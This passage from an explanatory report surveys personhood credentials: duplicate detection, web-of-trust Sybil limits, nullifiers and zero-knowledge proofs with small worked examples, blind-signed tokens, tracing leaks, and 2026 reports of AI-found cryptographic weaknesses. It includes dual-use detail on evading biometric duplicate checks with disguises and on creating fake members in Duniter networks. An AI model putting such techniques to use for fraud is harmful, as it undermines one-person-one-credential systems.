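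*BioBind* reproduced this race on a simplified, unencrypted model of a gallery, after ten honest enrolments. It then added a rule that cancels a session if the gallery has changed since that session's search. This rule stopped the woman's second session, and when she tried again, the search found her. The rule also stops a stranger who happens to enrol at the same moment, although he succeeds on his next try. Such collisions might be frequent in a system with hundreds of scanners, and *BioBind* did not establish how many simultaneous enrolments its design could handle.

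They did not audit World's live service either. Its published protocol did not show whether the service meets the first three conditions, which is a reason to ask World about them but not evidence that anyone has exploited a gap.

An issuer that meets all four conditions will still miss some duplicates because the software sometimes fails to recognise a face or an eye. In one run of the *BioBind* prototype, every step of the protocol worked, but the search did not recognise a second photograph of someone already enrolled, and that person received a second credential.

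The researchers tested how much a change of appearance helps a cheat, using a database of 98 people photographed with different expressions, head positions and coverings. They enrolled a neutral photograph of each person and presented the other photographs as attempts to enrol again, leaving out poses that staff would reject, such as a full profile. Of 3,273 attempts, 1.8% escaped detection. Covering the eyes or letting hair fall over the face worked best, escaping detection about 6% of the time. The people in the database were following a photographer's instructions, so a cheat who experimented with disguises might do better.

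The threshold in this test allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons, which is far too loose for a large database. By the formula above, an issuer with 10,000 people enrolled would wrongly refuse 63% of honest newcomers. When the researchers tightened the threshold to one in 100,000, the share of disguised attempts that went undetected rose to 4.6%. In a separate test on celebrity photographs from the web, the software would have missed more than 60% of repeat enrolments at a threshold strict enough for a million people. The software was a public face-recognition model from 2018, and a current one might do much better. Still, the results support World's choice of irises for the duplicate check.

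A small chance of escaping detection becomes large if the cheat can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1.8% chance and the attempts were independent, about 38 attempts would give the cheat an even chance of getting a second credential. At 6%, about 11 would be enough. Real attempts are not independent, since a disguise that failed once will probably fail again, but a determined cheat would switch to another disguise. According to *BioBind*, the probability that anyone obtains two credentials is at most the probability of breaking the protocol plus the number of attempts multiplied by the miss rate. For ten attempts at 1.8%, the second term is 18%.

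The issuer therefore has to limit attempts, but it can't count a person's attempts until it has recognised the person. A search that outputs only "match" or "no match" makes this harder, because a failed attempt doesn't show whose template matched. *BioBind* relies by default on staff at the enrolment station, who can notice when the same person returns in disguise. World is planning to adapt the Orb for self-service, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*. Without staff, World would need another way to limit attempts.

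### Vouching

In a web of trust, members vouch for people they know, which requires neither a government nor a scanner. The issuer starts with some trusted members, called seeds, whom it has checked in another way, perhaps by their documents or at an in-person gathering. A newcomer with enough endorsements can join and eventually vouch for others.

Vouching can work well for checking that an applicant is human, since colleagues who have seen him in person for years are well placed to confirm it. They are much less able to confirm that he has not already enrolled. Members of his choir may know him by a different name and vouch for him just as sincerely, and he would then have two credentials although only he lied. Adler and colleagues identify this as the method's main weakness, since each group of friends sees only part of a person's life.

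If the people vouching are dishonest, the check that an applicant is human also fails, as Douceur warned, but a network's rules can limit how many fake members they admit. In *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, Isenmann (2025) examined how well such rules work. Duniter is software for running currencies that pay each member a kind of basic income, so anyone who enrols fake members collects extra money.

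In the first such currency, Ğ1, a newcomer needs endorsements from at least five members, and no member can endorse more than 100 people. Every member must also be at most five endorsements away from at least 80% of the network's well-connected members. This distance rule is meant to stop attackers from creating a long branch of fake accounts that only endorse one another.

In the worst case, the rules do little to stop attackers. Once attackers have a few fake members, each new fake needs only one endorsement from the layer above it and can get the other four from fakes in its own layer. Each fake can endorse 100 others, so every layer can be up to 96 times as large as the one before. Isenmann calculates that a group of attackers could create about 20 billion fake members, more than twice the world's population. But this would require every well-connected member to have endorsed every attacker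 directly, which is hardly possible if people endorse only those they know well.

Isenmann also simulated a simpler attack on the real network as of April 2020, when it had 2,590 members. He drew 100,000 random groups of five members and calculated how many fakes each group could create. Groups could usually create about 100, which is as many as five people can admit directly if each gives 100 endorsements and each fake needs five. Any further fakes endorsed by those fakes were generally too far from the well-connected members to be admitted. A few groups were better placed and could create about 1,500.

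The simulated attack was deliberately basic, so cleverer attackers could do more damage than these figures show. But Isenmann left out Duniter's time limits, under which a member can give only one endorsement every five days. At that pace, five attackers would need about 500 days to admit their first 100 fakes, and someone might notice in the meantime. He also ignored the removal of members who no longer meet the distance rule. He suspects that these removals help attackers, who could create so many well-connected fakes that honest members fall outside the required distance.

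A hundred fakes from five people is few compared with what a bot operator can create with email addresses, but far more than a limit of one credential per person allows. Tighter rules would not easily fix this, because the software cannot distinguish five attackers admitting fakes from five honest members introducing friends. Any limit strict enough to stop the attackers would also stop the network from growing.

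Some designs therefore keep vouching but check for duplicates another way. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) proposes two kinds of credential. A trusted authority issues one to certify that the holder is unique, and people who have dealt with the holder issue the other to record reputation and real-world interactions. Adler and colleagues suggest adding a biometric check to the web of trust. Each member could have a private profile picture that only a few trusted contacts can see, and software could compare the pictures for duplicates without revealing them. They acknowledge that people who chose vouching to avoid biometrics may not want this.

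## How a holder proves personhood without being identified

Enrolment can end the same way regardless of how an issuer checks its applicants. The applicant's phone stores a secret number, and the issuer adds a matching public key to its list of valid credentials. When she joins a forum, her phone must prove that it holds the secret number for one of the listed keys, without revealing which one. It must also give the forum a nullifier, a number that is the same if she tries to join again but different at every other service.

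### A worked example

An example with small numbers shows how this works. Every result is the remainder after dividing by 23, so 4^3 = 64 becomes 18. The powers of 2 then cycle through eleven different numbers, so exponents that differ by 11 give the same result.

The woman's phone picks the secret 3, computes 2^3 mod 23 = 8 and sends 8 to the issuer as her public key. Each service has its own base. Service A's base is 4, so her nullifier there is 4^3 mod 23 = 18. Service B's base is 9, so her nullifier there is 9^3 mod 23 = 16. If she tries to join A again, her wallet computes 18 again, and A finds 18 in its records and refuses her. If A and B compare records, her two nullifiers don't match.

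She could get around this by sending A a made-up number instead of 18. Her wallet therefore has to prove that the same secret lies behind 8 and 18:

1. The wallet picks a random number, 5, and sends A two commitments, 2^5 = 9 and 4^5 = 12.
2. A replies with a random challenge, 4.
3. The wallet multiplies the challenge by the secret and adds its random number: 5 + 4 × 3 = 17. It subtracts 11 and sends the response 6.
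4. A checks that 2^6 = 9 × 8^4 and that 4^6 = 12 × 18^4. Both sides of the first equation are 18, and both sides of the second are 2, so A accepts.

The first equation holds because 2^(5 + 4 × 3) is the same as 2^5 × (2^3)^4. The second holds for the same reason, with 4 in place of 2.

Suppose she wants a second account and claims that her nullifier is 12, which is 4^5 and would belong to someone with the secret 5. Her one response has to satisfy both equations, which is possible for only one of the eleven challenges, whatever commitments she sent. She has to commit before she sees the challenge, so she has one chance in eleven. A real system has so many possible challenges that she has practically no chance.

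A does not learn the secret, because the random 5 hides it in the response. A could even have written the whole record of the exchange without her. It could pick the challenge 4 and the response 6 first, then work out the commitments that make the equations balance, which are 9 and 12, as in the real exchange. Anyone could produce this record from 8 and 18 alone, so it can't contain any further information about the secret. This makes the proof zero-knowledge. The real exchange convinces A only because A received the commitments before choosing the challenge.

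The wallet must pick a new random number each time. If it used 5 again and received the challenge 7, it would respond with 4, and A could subtract one response from the other and solve for the secret. In practice, the wallet usually computes the challenge itself by hashing the commitments, instead of waiting to receive one. A hash is a function that turns any input into a random-looking number that nobody can feasibly control or reverse.

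### Hiding which key is hers

The wallet has so far shown every service the same public key, 8, which A and B could use to recognise her. She can hide the key by using a ring signature, which shows that the signer is one of a group without showing which one.

Suppose the list also contains a stranger's key, 13. The wallet doesn't have his secret, so it makes up his part of the exchange, as A could have. It picks the challenge 2 and the response 1 for him, which gives the commitments 6 and 2. For the holder's own key, it makes the honest commitments 9 and 12. A receives all four commitments and sends the challenge 6. The challenges for the two keys must add up to 6. The stranger's is already 2, so hers is 4, which the wallet can answer with the response 6, as before.

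A checks both pairs of equations and confirms that 4 + 2 = 6. This shows that 18 belongs to one of the two keys, but A can't tell which half of the exchange the wallet invented. Someone who knew neither secret would have to choose both challenges in advance, and their sum would match A's challenge only by luck.

This version needs two equations for every key on the list, so 18 million keys would need 36 million. A set-membership proof is much shorter. The issuer hashes the keys in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single number remains, which it publishes. For 18 million keys, a chain of about 25 hashes connects any one of them to the published number, and the wallet proves in zero knowledge that it knows such a chain. The issuer can instead sign each credential. The wallet then proves that it has a valid signature, and no service needs the list.

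The toy group is too small for real use, because anyone can try all eleven exponents and find that 2^3 = 8. Real systems use groups with around 10^77 elements, too many for anyone to try every exponent.

The bases in the example are also unsafe, even in a large group. Because 4 is 2^2, her nullifier at A is the square of her public key, 8^2 = 18. Anyone with the issuer's list could square every key and find out who owns each account. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, avoid this in their design for the European Union's digital identity wallet by hashing the service's name to get its base. Nobody then knows which power of 2 the base is, so nobody can compute the nullifier from the public key.

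The same calculation appears in several other designs. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) proposes adding it to BBS, a signature scheme built for zero-knowledge proofs. Without this addition, BBS gives a service no way to recognise a returning holder. The blockchain company Parity describes a similar rule for its system, in which a key produces a different fixed alias in each context.

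### Keeping the secret from the issuer

An issuer that knew her secret could compute her nullifier at any service. It would calculate 4^3 = 18, ask A who has the nullifier 18, and read her posts. It could also log in as her. So her phone picks the secret, and the issuer receives only a commitment to it, such as the 8 in the example.

The issuer still has to ensure that each person has only one secret. Mayrhofer and colleagues point out that a holder with several secrets can use each one to get the full permitted number of pseudonyms at every service. They suggest that the issuer keep the commitment on file and require the same one when it renews the credential. So an issuer that checks every iris perfectly could still break the credential limit by letting people change their secrets.

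The nullifier never changes, which exposes a second sign-up but also makes a leak hard to repair. Anyone who gets the holder's secret can compute all her nullifiers, including those for accounts she opened years ago. Mayrhofer and colleagues add that a future quantum computer could do the same to pseudonyms of this simple type, although more resource-intensive types would resist it.

A dishonest service could also ask for another service's nullifier. If B claims to be A and her wallet accepts the claim, B receives the number 18 and can match her with her account at A. The wallet therefore has to take the service's name from the certificate that identifies the site on the encrypted connection.

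Computing the nullifier from something the holder already has, instead of from the secret, would be simpler but can be risky. *zk-X509* (Bak, 2026) explains the risk for digital certificates, about 20 million of which are used in Korea for banking, government services and online shopping. A hash of the certificate's public key would reveal a second sign-up, but banks and government portals see that key whenever the owner uses the certificate. Any of them could hash it and look for the result among a service's accounts.

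A nullifier made from an ID number would be even easier to trace, because an attacker could try every possible number until one matched, just as they could with an issuer's scrambled list of used numbers. A government would only have to try the numbers it has issued.

In Bak's solution, the owner signs a fixed text that includes the service's address, then hashes the signature to get the nullifier. Only the owner can produce the signature, so only the owner can compute the nullifier. The wallet proves in zero knowledge that the signature is valid for a genuine certificate, without revealing the signature or the certificate.

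However, this works only if a key can produce just one valid signature for each text. In ECDSA, one of the two signature schemes that Bak supports, each signature uses a random number. Ordinary software chooses that number by a fixed rule, so it produces the same signature every time. But someone who could run her own signing software with her key could break the rule and produce different valid signatures. The check Bak describes would accept them, so she could get a new nullifier for each account. The other scheme, an older form of RSA, allows only one valid signature for each text, and most of the Korean certificates use RSA. The toy example also avoids this problem, because 4^3 has only one value.

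### Blind-signed tokens

Some services need to confirm that a visitor is a person but don't need to recognise her when she returns. For these services, the issuer can hand out tokens that work roughly like cinema tickets. A blind signature, which Chaum invented in the 1980s, lets the issuer sign each token without seeing it.

This example also uses small numbers, this time with remainders after dividing by 55. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the 27th power, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it, because the two operations undo each other.

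The holder's browser picks a random token, 9, and a random blinding number, 2. It multiplies 9 by 2^3 to get 72, which is 17 modulo 55, and sends 17 to the issuer. The issuer checks that the holder is allowed a token, raises 17 to the 27th power modulo 55, and returns the result, 8. The browser divides 8 by the blinding number to get 4, which is the issuer's signature on 9. When the holder visits a site, the browser sends it 9 and 4, and the site checks that 4^3, which is 64, equals 9 modulo 55.

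The issuer has seen 17 and 8, and the site has seen 9 and 4. They can't match these by pooling their records, because another token with another blinding number could equally have produced 17. In real systems the numbers are hundreds of digits long, so only the issuer can work out the signing exponent.

Privacy Pass is a web standard for such tokens. According to Porcelli, existing issuers confirm that a visitor has solved a puzzle or uses a genuine device, but not that the visitor is a person. In Porcelli's design, an issuer would check the holder's European identity wallet once per period and sign a batch of tokens for her browser to store. The browser would give one to each site that requests it. The site would check the token without contacting the issuer and refuse any token it had already seen.

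The site learns only which issuer signed the holder's blind token, so it can't tell when a person it banned yesterday returns today with another one. Blind tokens alone therefore don't give the holder a pseudonym at each service, as a personhood credential should, and a forum that wants one account per person needs another mechanism as well.

Stored tokens also have a minor weakness. They aren't tied to a particular site, so a dishonest site could use the token she gives it to enter another site. Her browser can prevent this by asking the issuer for a token made for that site, but then the issuer learns when she visits a site.

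*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun and Wood, 2026) describes a compromise between single-use tokens and reusable proofs. The holder gets one credential that she can present a fixed number of times, and nobody can link the presentations to one another or to the moment she received the credential.

### Proofs about existing documents

A wallet can also prove something about a document the holder already has. Several US states, including California and Arizona, issue driving licences in a standard digital format. The state hashes each entry, such as "over 18", together with a random number called a salt, then signs the list of hashes. To reveal one entry, the holder shows the signed list along with that entry and its salt. The salts stop a service from working out the other entries by hashing likely values.

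The service doesn't learn the holder's name this way, but it receives the state's signature, the licence's expiry time and a public key belonging to her phone. These are the same at every service, so services can use them to recognise her.

Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, replace this exchange with a zero-knowledge proof. Without showing the licence, the wallet proves that:

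- the state's signature on the licence is valid;
- the licence contains the entry she wants to reveal;
- the licence is in force today;
- the phone whose key is in the licence has just signed this session.

The phone's signature stops anyone from copying the licence to another phone and using it there. The service sees the state's public key, the name and value of one entry, the current time and a record of the session. The wallet hides everything else, including the expiry time and the phone's key.

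The proof is more complicated than in the toy example because the wallet has to prove that a computer program, which checks signatures and reads documents, gave the right answer. The wallet expresses the program as a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit. It then commits to its private inputs in an encoding that spreads any error widely, so the service can detect cheating by checking a small random sample.

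Earlier systems of this type were too slow for most uses. Frigo and shelat cite one that took 54 to 108 seconds for a simple age check, and another that took 61 to 160 seconds to present a credential. Their own system took 1.17 seconds to produce a proof on a Pixel 6 Pro, a phone from 2021, and 0.68 seconds to check one.

Much of the improvement came from proving signatures and hashes separately. ECDSA signatures use arithmetic with large numbers, while the hash function operates on individual bits and is nearly ten times faster to prove in arithmetic suited to bits. The wallet therefore makes two proofs, and a further check ensures that it used the same licence in both.

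Proofs based on BBS would be faster. In the same tests, the central step took about 10 milliseconds on a desktop processor with the closely related BBS+ scheme, compared with about 60 for ECDSA. But the ECDSA proof works with licences that people already hold, and Frigo and shelat report that the signing hardware of many government issuers supports only RSA or ECDSA, as do the security chips in phones.

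Other groups are trying to make these proofs faster. Crescent, a rival system, does most of the computation once per credential, so each later proof is quick. According to eid-privacy's *crescent longfellow showdown* (2025), this preparation takes 140 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes on a workstation for a mobile driving licence. Microsoft's *Vega Low Latency Zero Knowledge Proofs over Existing Credentials* (2026) aims to make a proof in about 200 milliseconds on ordinary hardware and check it in tens of milliseconds. It also aims to require no changes by the issuer and no trusted setup, meaning shared parameters that users must trust somebody to have generated honestly.

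These proofs hide the holder so well that they don't by themselves limit how many accounts one person can open. Frigo and shelat's proof contains no nullifier, so a forum that relied on it could not tell whether fifty accounts came from fifty drivers or one. According to Porcelli, the European Commission's specifications for zero-knowledge proofs in the wallet also omit pseudonyms, and the published version of the proof always reveals at least one entry.

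Mayrhofer and colleagues show how to add a nullifier. The issuer includes a commitment to the holder's secret in the document, and the wallet also proves that it computed the nullifier from that secret. Eight more blocks of hashing should be enough for the extra work, and would take the phone about 0.13 seconds, going by Frigo and shelat's timings.

A larger obstacle is that the issuer now has to add something new to every document, and avoiding that was the main attraction of using existing documents. The issuer could instead compute the nullifier from details already in the document, but then anyone who knew those details could trace the holder.

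| | Blind-signed token | Proof about an existing document | Proof with a nullifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the service sees | The issuer and a random number | The issuer and one entry, such as "over 18" | The issuer, a pseudonym for this service and any entry she reveals |
| Can it recognise her next time? | No | No | Yes |
| When her device contacts the issuer | Whenever it needs more tokens | When the document needs renewing | When the document needs renewing |
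| What the issuer must change | It must sign tokens | Nothing | It must add a commitment to her secret |

Tokens remain attractive for sites that ask for proof on every visit, because a token is only a few hundred bytes and takes almost no time to check. A proof by Frigo and shelat's method was 291 kilobytes even for a simplified credential, and checking a driving licence took half a second on a desktop processor. That is acceptable when someone opens an account, but probably not every time they load a page.

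### Defining security precisely

Before cryptographers consider a system private, they define what an attacker would have to achieve and prove that achieving it is as hard as solving some well-studied problem. They don't consider it private just because nobody has found a way to trace its users.

Mayrhofer and colleagues sketch such a definition as a game. A service may ask to see the pseudonyms of any users at any sites. It then names two users, Alice and Bob, and a site where it has seen neither user's pseudonym. A coin flip decides which of them registers there, and the service has to guess who it was. It may look at any number of their other pseudonyms, and the issuer may help it. The system is private if the service can do barely better than random guessing.

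Choudhuri and colleagues use a different kind of definition, called an ideal functionality. It describes an imaginary intermediary who never lies, makes mistakes or reveals more than it should. In a simple personhood system, the intermediary would register each person once. When someone joined a forum, it would tell the forum only that the newcomer was a registered person with no account there yet. A real protocol is secure by this standard if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against the intermediary. This covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

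Their ideal functionalities cover resistance to Sybil attacks, unlinkability between contexts, and authenticated personhood, which means roughly that a genuine credential backs the claim to be a person. They then use personhood credentials, relationship credentials and zero-knowledge proofs to build protocols that achieve these properties.

The framework includes relationship credentials, issued by people who have dealt with the holder, because it tries to establish more than the 2024 white paper did. It aims to show that a participant is reputable as well as real and unique, optionally with attributes such as age or employer. In a related project, Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes companies, universities and communities as possible issuers of the personhood credential, which would show that the holder is unique within that group. Members would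 then exchange relationship credentials with one another.

A proof of this type assumes that the authority issues credentials correctly. If a university enrols a student twice, the protocol will protect both of her credentials equally well, and she can appear on a forum as two people. The proof also covers only the messages in the protocol, not the other information her phone sends whenever it goes online.

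### Leaks outside the proof

The most obvious leak is the holder's network address, which every site needs to send pages back. If she visits two forums from home on the same evening, both see the same address and can guess that the two pseudonyms belong to one household. Her internet provider can see that she contacted an issuer and which forums she visited, though it can't read the messages. Porcelli proposes connecting through Tor, but sites already challenge Tor users more often than other visitors.

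Timing can also reveal who a holder is. Suppose 50,000 people get tokens from an issuer in a month, but only three of them get theirs in the minute before someone opens an account at a small forum. Even though the blind signature works perfectly, the forum and the issuer can together narrow the newcomer down to three likely people. Porcelli therefore has browsers collect tokens well before they need them. Reusable proofs mostly avoid the problem because the wallet doesn't contact the issuer before a visit.

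Checking whether a credential is still valid can also reveal when its holder visits. If the forum asked the issuer about a particular credential, the issuer would know that its holder had just arrived. The forum can avoid this by downloading the whole list of cancelled credentials, since that request is the same for every visitor.

A holder's anonymity is limited by the number of people she could be. If a village library has issued twelve credentials, a forum's operators who see the library's public key can tell that she is one of twelve people. If she also reveals that she is over 65, that may leave only two. Relationship credentials could make this worse, because few people have three particular kinds of colleague who vouch for them. Frigo and shelat suggest hiding the issuer as well, by having the holder prove only that it is on an approved list, and Bak's system does this.

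However, Bak's system also publishes the certificate's exact expiry time with each registration. That time is the same wherever the owner registers, so if few users share it, an observer can link the owner's registrations even though their nullifiers differ.

A dishonest issuer can single out one holder by signing her tokens with a key it uses for nobody else. Every site she visits would then recognise her by the key needed to check the signature. Porcelli's defence is a public list of issuers' keys. The holder's browser accepts only signatures made with the issuer's listed key, so the issuer has to use the same key for everyone.

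The European identity wallet has a related weakness because its current design uses ordinary signed documents with salted hashes instead of zero-knowledge proofs. In a 2026 keynote, Lehmann explained that services could recognise a holder by the issuer's signature and her phone's public key. Batch issuance prevents this. The issuer gives her many single-use copies of the same document, each with a different signature and key, so two services that compare their records find no match in either.

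This doesn't protect her from the issuer, which made all the copies and could keep a record of them. A service could then identify her just by sending the issuer a copy and asking whose it was. Some people consider this too cumbersome or too conspicuous to be a serious danger, since the issuer would have to store everything it signed and answer a query for every visit.

*Invisible Traces* (Burmeister, Fennig and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest issuer can prepare the documents so that any service with a short tracing key can identify the holder by itself, without the records or the queries. The holder can't detect this. For example, the issuer could make each salt by encrypting the holder's ID number. The result looks just as random as a real salt, but a service with the key can decrypt the salt of any entry the holder reveals and read the number.

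Burmeister and colleagues found several undetectable attacks of this general kind on the batch-issued documents and propose lightweight countermeasures that provably stop them. An issuer that keeps full records could still trace holders. According to a passage on the European wallet quoted in Frigo, shelat and colleagues' (2026) *libZK*, tracing by issuers "cannot be fully eliminated when using attestation formats based on salted hashes". The passage calls zero-knowledge proofs the only viable mitigation, because they let a service check the document without receiving the salts or the signature.

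Mayrhofer and colleagues also consider batches impractical. For each copy, the issuer must run another operation on expensive signing hardware, and a holder who runs out while offline can't get more. If her wallet then reuses a copy, the services that received it can link her visits without the issuer's help.

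## Two things AI is assumed unable to do

Personhood credentials depend on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography. In a 2024 interview with Zewe, South said that even the most sophisticated AIs "can't fake or break cryptography". In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

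In a footnote to the white paper, Adler and colleagues explain that they trust cryptography because nobody, human or AI, knew an efficient way to solve certain mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers. That was a fair description of what people knew in 2024, but it didn't prove that no efficient method exists. Cryptographers trust that these problems are hard because skilled people have tried for decades to solve them efficiently and failed, so there is less reason for that trust once a new kind of solver starts trying.

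### Physical presence

No machine can yet pass for a human in person, so the first assumption still holds wherever an issuer requires applicants to appear in person. (An attacker can pay someone to go instead, but that is a separate weakness.) Many enrolments, however, don't have this requirement.

An applicant has to appear in person for an iris scan at World's Orb, for a pseudonym party, or at an issuer whose staff check documents. Someone who reads a passport chip at home with a phone has already appeared in person, at the passport office. South allowed for this by naming a relationship with the government, such as a tax number, as an alternative to appearing in person. Porcelli goes furthest, with an issuer that relies entirely on the records EU states already keep of their residents. In a web of trust, members have presumably met, but nobody can check when or where.

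Porcelli also describes systems that never require people to appear in person. Idena, for example, verified people by having them all take a test at the same time, and two other designs, PACT and MoLE, accept an existing account, subscription or phone number. These systems assume that AI will fail a test or that attackers can't afford phone numbers, and both assumptions are now unlikely to hold.

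Enrolment with a passport chip relies mostly on AI being unable to break cryptography, rather than on its being unable to appear in person. AI can produce a face for the online check, so the country's signature on the chip's data is the effective limit on the number of credentials.

An attacker who could forge the signature could invent a person, generate a photograph, sign the photograph together with an unused passport number, and generate a matching video for the face check. The duplicate check would find nothing because the number is new. Some chips also hold a secret key that lets a phone confirm it is reading the original chip, but the country vouches for that key with the same signature, so software could still complete the whole enrolment. The issuer could catch this by asking the passport office whether the number exists, but the office would then learn who was enrolling.

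If passport signatures could be forged, an issuer that sees its applicants in person would be harmed much less than one that doesn't, because somebody would have to bring in each forged passport. One accomplice might make several visits under different names, but hardly 1,000. Passport offices could not repair the damage quickly, because many passports are valid for ten years. A signature made in 2026 may have to resist attack until 2036.

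### What AI has found in cryptography

The first results came in July 2026. Researchers at Anthropic used the model Claude Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected a system in production, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

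Outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack by running it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to check. According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), even a computer-checked proof of such a result depends on how someone worded the theorem, and judging the wording often takes a human expert.

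On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main US standards for resisting quantum computers. The papers describe a theoretical attack relevant to two of these post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures. CyberScoop's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026) reports that the attack would almost certainly require a quantum computer and nearly unimaginable computing power. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On 3 December, NIST (2026) responded that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster.

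A separate discovery matters more for credentials that people already hold. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" but said they posed no immediate and widespread threat. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. He told journalists that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

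Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had found the weaknesses separately (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so replacing faulty software would not remove them, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

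As of 6 December, neither the companies nor the US government had named the affected standards or said whether the findings weaken them or break them completely, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026). Whitehouse also declined to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. No report shows that anyone has used these findings to forge a personhood credential or trace its holder. South's remark is no longer reliable as a general rule, but people outside a small group can't tell how wrong it is.

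Most of the public clues point to elliptic curves. Signature schemes such as ECDSA do arithmetic with points on these curves, and P-256 is one of the most popular. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, if their keys use ECDSA on P-256. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces the change but doesn't explain what is wrong with the curve. The US National Security Agency has told operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several methods. Le Fil IA's *Filippo Valsorda déduit de l'avis de la NSA que les courbes elliptiques* (2026), an AI-written summary of French reporting, lists most elliptic curves among them, along with pairings, the extra operation on curves that BBS signatures need.

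None of this is proof. The agency does not currently approve those methods for national security systems, and it did not tell operators that anyone had broken them. In the blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), int08h collects the clues and concludes that P-256 is probably much weaker than people had assumed, but has "no idea" how much weaker. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, argues that the discovery concerns elliptic curves and does not affect RSA. If so, it would affect much of the technology behind personhood credentials. Frigo and shelat, for instance, built their driving-licence proof around ECDSA signatures on P-256.

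### What a break would do to each component

An issuer's signing key is the most valuable target, because an attacker who breaks it can create any number of credentials. The attacker would compute the secret key from the public one, which every service has, and sign credentials for people who don't exist. Each invented person would have a different nullifier, so a forum that allows one account per credential would not detect the fraud.

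Because the proofs are private, the forgeries would also be hard to find. The forum sees a valid proof but not the credential behind it, so it can't check with the issuer that the credential is on record. The issuer would probably have to replace its key and give everyone a new credential. A public list of holders' keys resists forgery better, because a forged signature doesn't add a key to the list, and the issuer can compare the number of keys with the number of people it has enrolled.

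But a list exposes holders to another attack. In the toy example, the woman's public key was 2^3 = 8, and recovering the 3 from the 8 is called the discrete logarithm problem. Someone who could solve it in a real group could recover every holder's secret from the issuer's list, and use each secret to compute all of that holder's nullifiers, old and new.

Services could do this without the list. A could recover her secret exponent, 3, from its own base, 4, and her nullifier, 18. It could then compute her nullifier at B, 9^3 = 16, and ask B what that member has posted. Hashing the service's name to get the base would not prevent this, because A would still know its base. The leak comes from the nullifier, not the zero-knowledge proof. The attack would link her pseudonyms without naming her, unless the issuer had kept her name with her public key or one of the accounts revealed who she was.

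If the mathematics is weakened but not broken, the damage depends on how much an attack costs. Suppose recovering one secret took $100,000 of computing. A fraud ring might pay that for an issuer's key, and a government might pay it to unmask one dissident, but nobody would pay it for each of 18 million holders. That would change if an attacker could reuse most of the work from one key to the next.

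Forgery becomes possible only after the cryptography is broken, but linking also works on records made before then. US officials warn that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and a forum's stored nullifiers could likewise be collected now and linked later. Iris codes are also at risk in transit. World splits each code among several computers, but someone who recorded all the encrypted pieces on their way there could reassemble the code if the encryption later failed.

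A better method of factoring would break only one of the two protections of blind-signed RSA tokens. Attackers could forge tokens but still couldn't trace them, an asymmetry Chaum wanted in 1985. In the earlier example, the issuer saw the blinded number 17, and the site saw the token 9 with the signature 4. Anyone who factors 55 into 5 × 11 can work out the signing exponent, 27, and sign as many new tokens as they like. But they still can't tell which token was blinded to produce 17, because the records don't contain that information. The token 8, with the signature 2, would fit just as well, since its owner could have used the blinding number 4, and 8 × 4^3 is also 17 modulo 55.

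### Post-quantum replacements

NIST has standardised post-quantum replacements for ordinary signatures and for agreeing on encryption keys, and *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out its plan for moving those two jobs to the new standards. The standards do not include blind signatures or anonymous credentials, so post-quantum versions of those have to come from research. *Lattice-Based Blind Signatures* (Beullens, Lyubashevsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a blind signature scheme with signatures of 22 kilobytes. *A Framework for Practical Anonymous Credentials from Lattices* (Bootle, Lyubashevsky and colleagues, 2023) reduces the proof for a hidden credential to a few dozen kilobytes.

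| Building block | Common choice today | Post-quantum replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issuer's ordinary signature | ECDSA on P-256, 64 bytes | ML-DSA, at least 2,420 bytes |
| Agreeing on an encryption key | Elliptic curve, 32 bytes each way | ML-KEM, about 1,100 bytes each way at the usual strength |
| Blind-signed token | RSA, 256 bytes | Lattice blind signature, about 22 kilobytes |
| Proof of a hidden credential | BBS, a few hundred bytes | Lattice credential, a few dozen kilobytes |
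| Nullifier | A power of the service's base | A hash of the secret and the service's name, with a general-purpose proof of perhaps hundreds of kilobytes |

An extra two kilobytes hardly matters in a driving licence, but a 22-kilobyte token is more of a burden for a site that asks for one on every visit. In the meantime, an issuer of RSA tokens could switch to 3,072-bit keys, which the National Security Agency suggests as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded. Each signature would grow only from 256 to 384 bytes.

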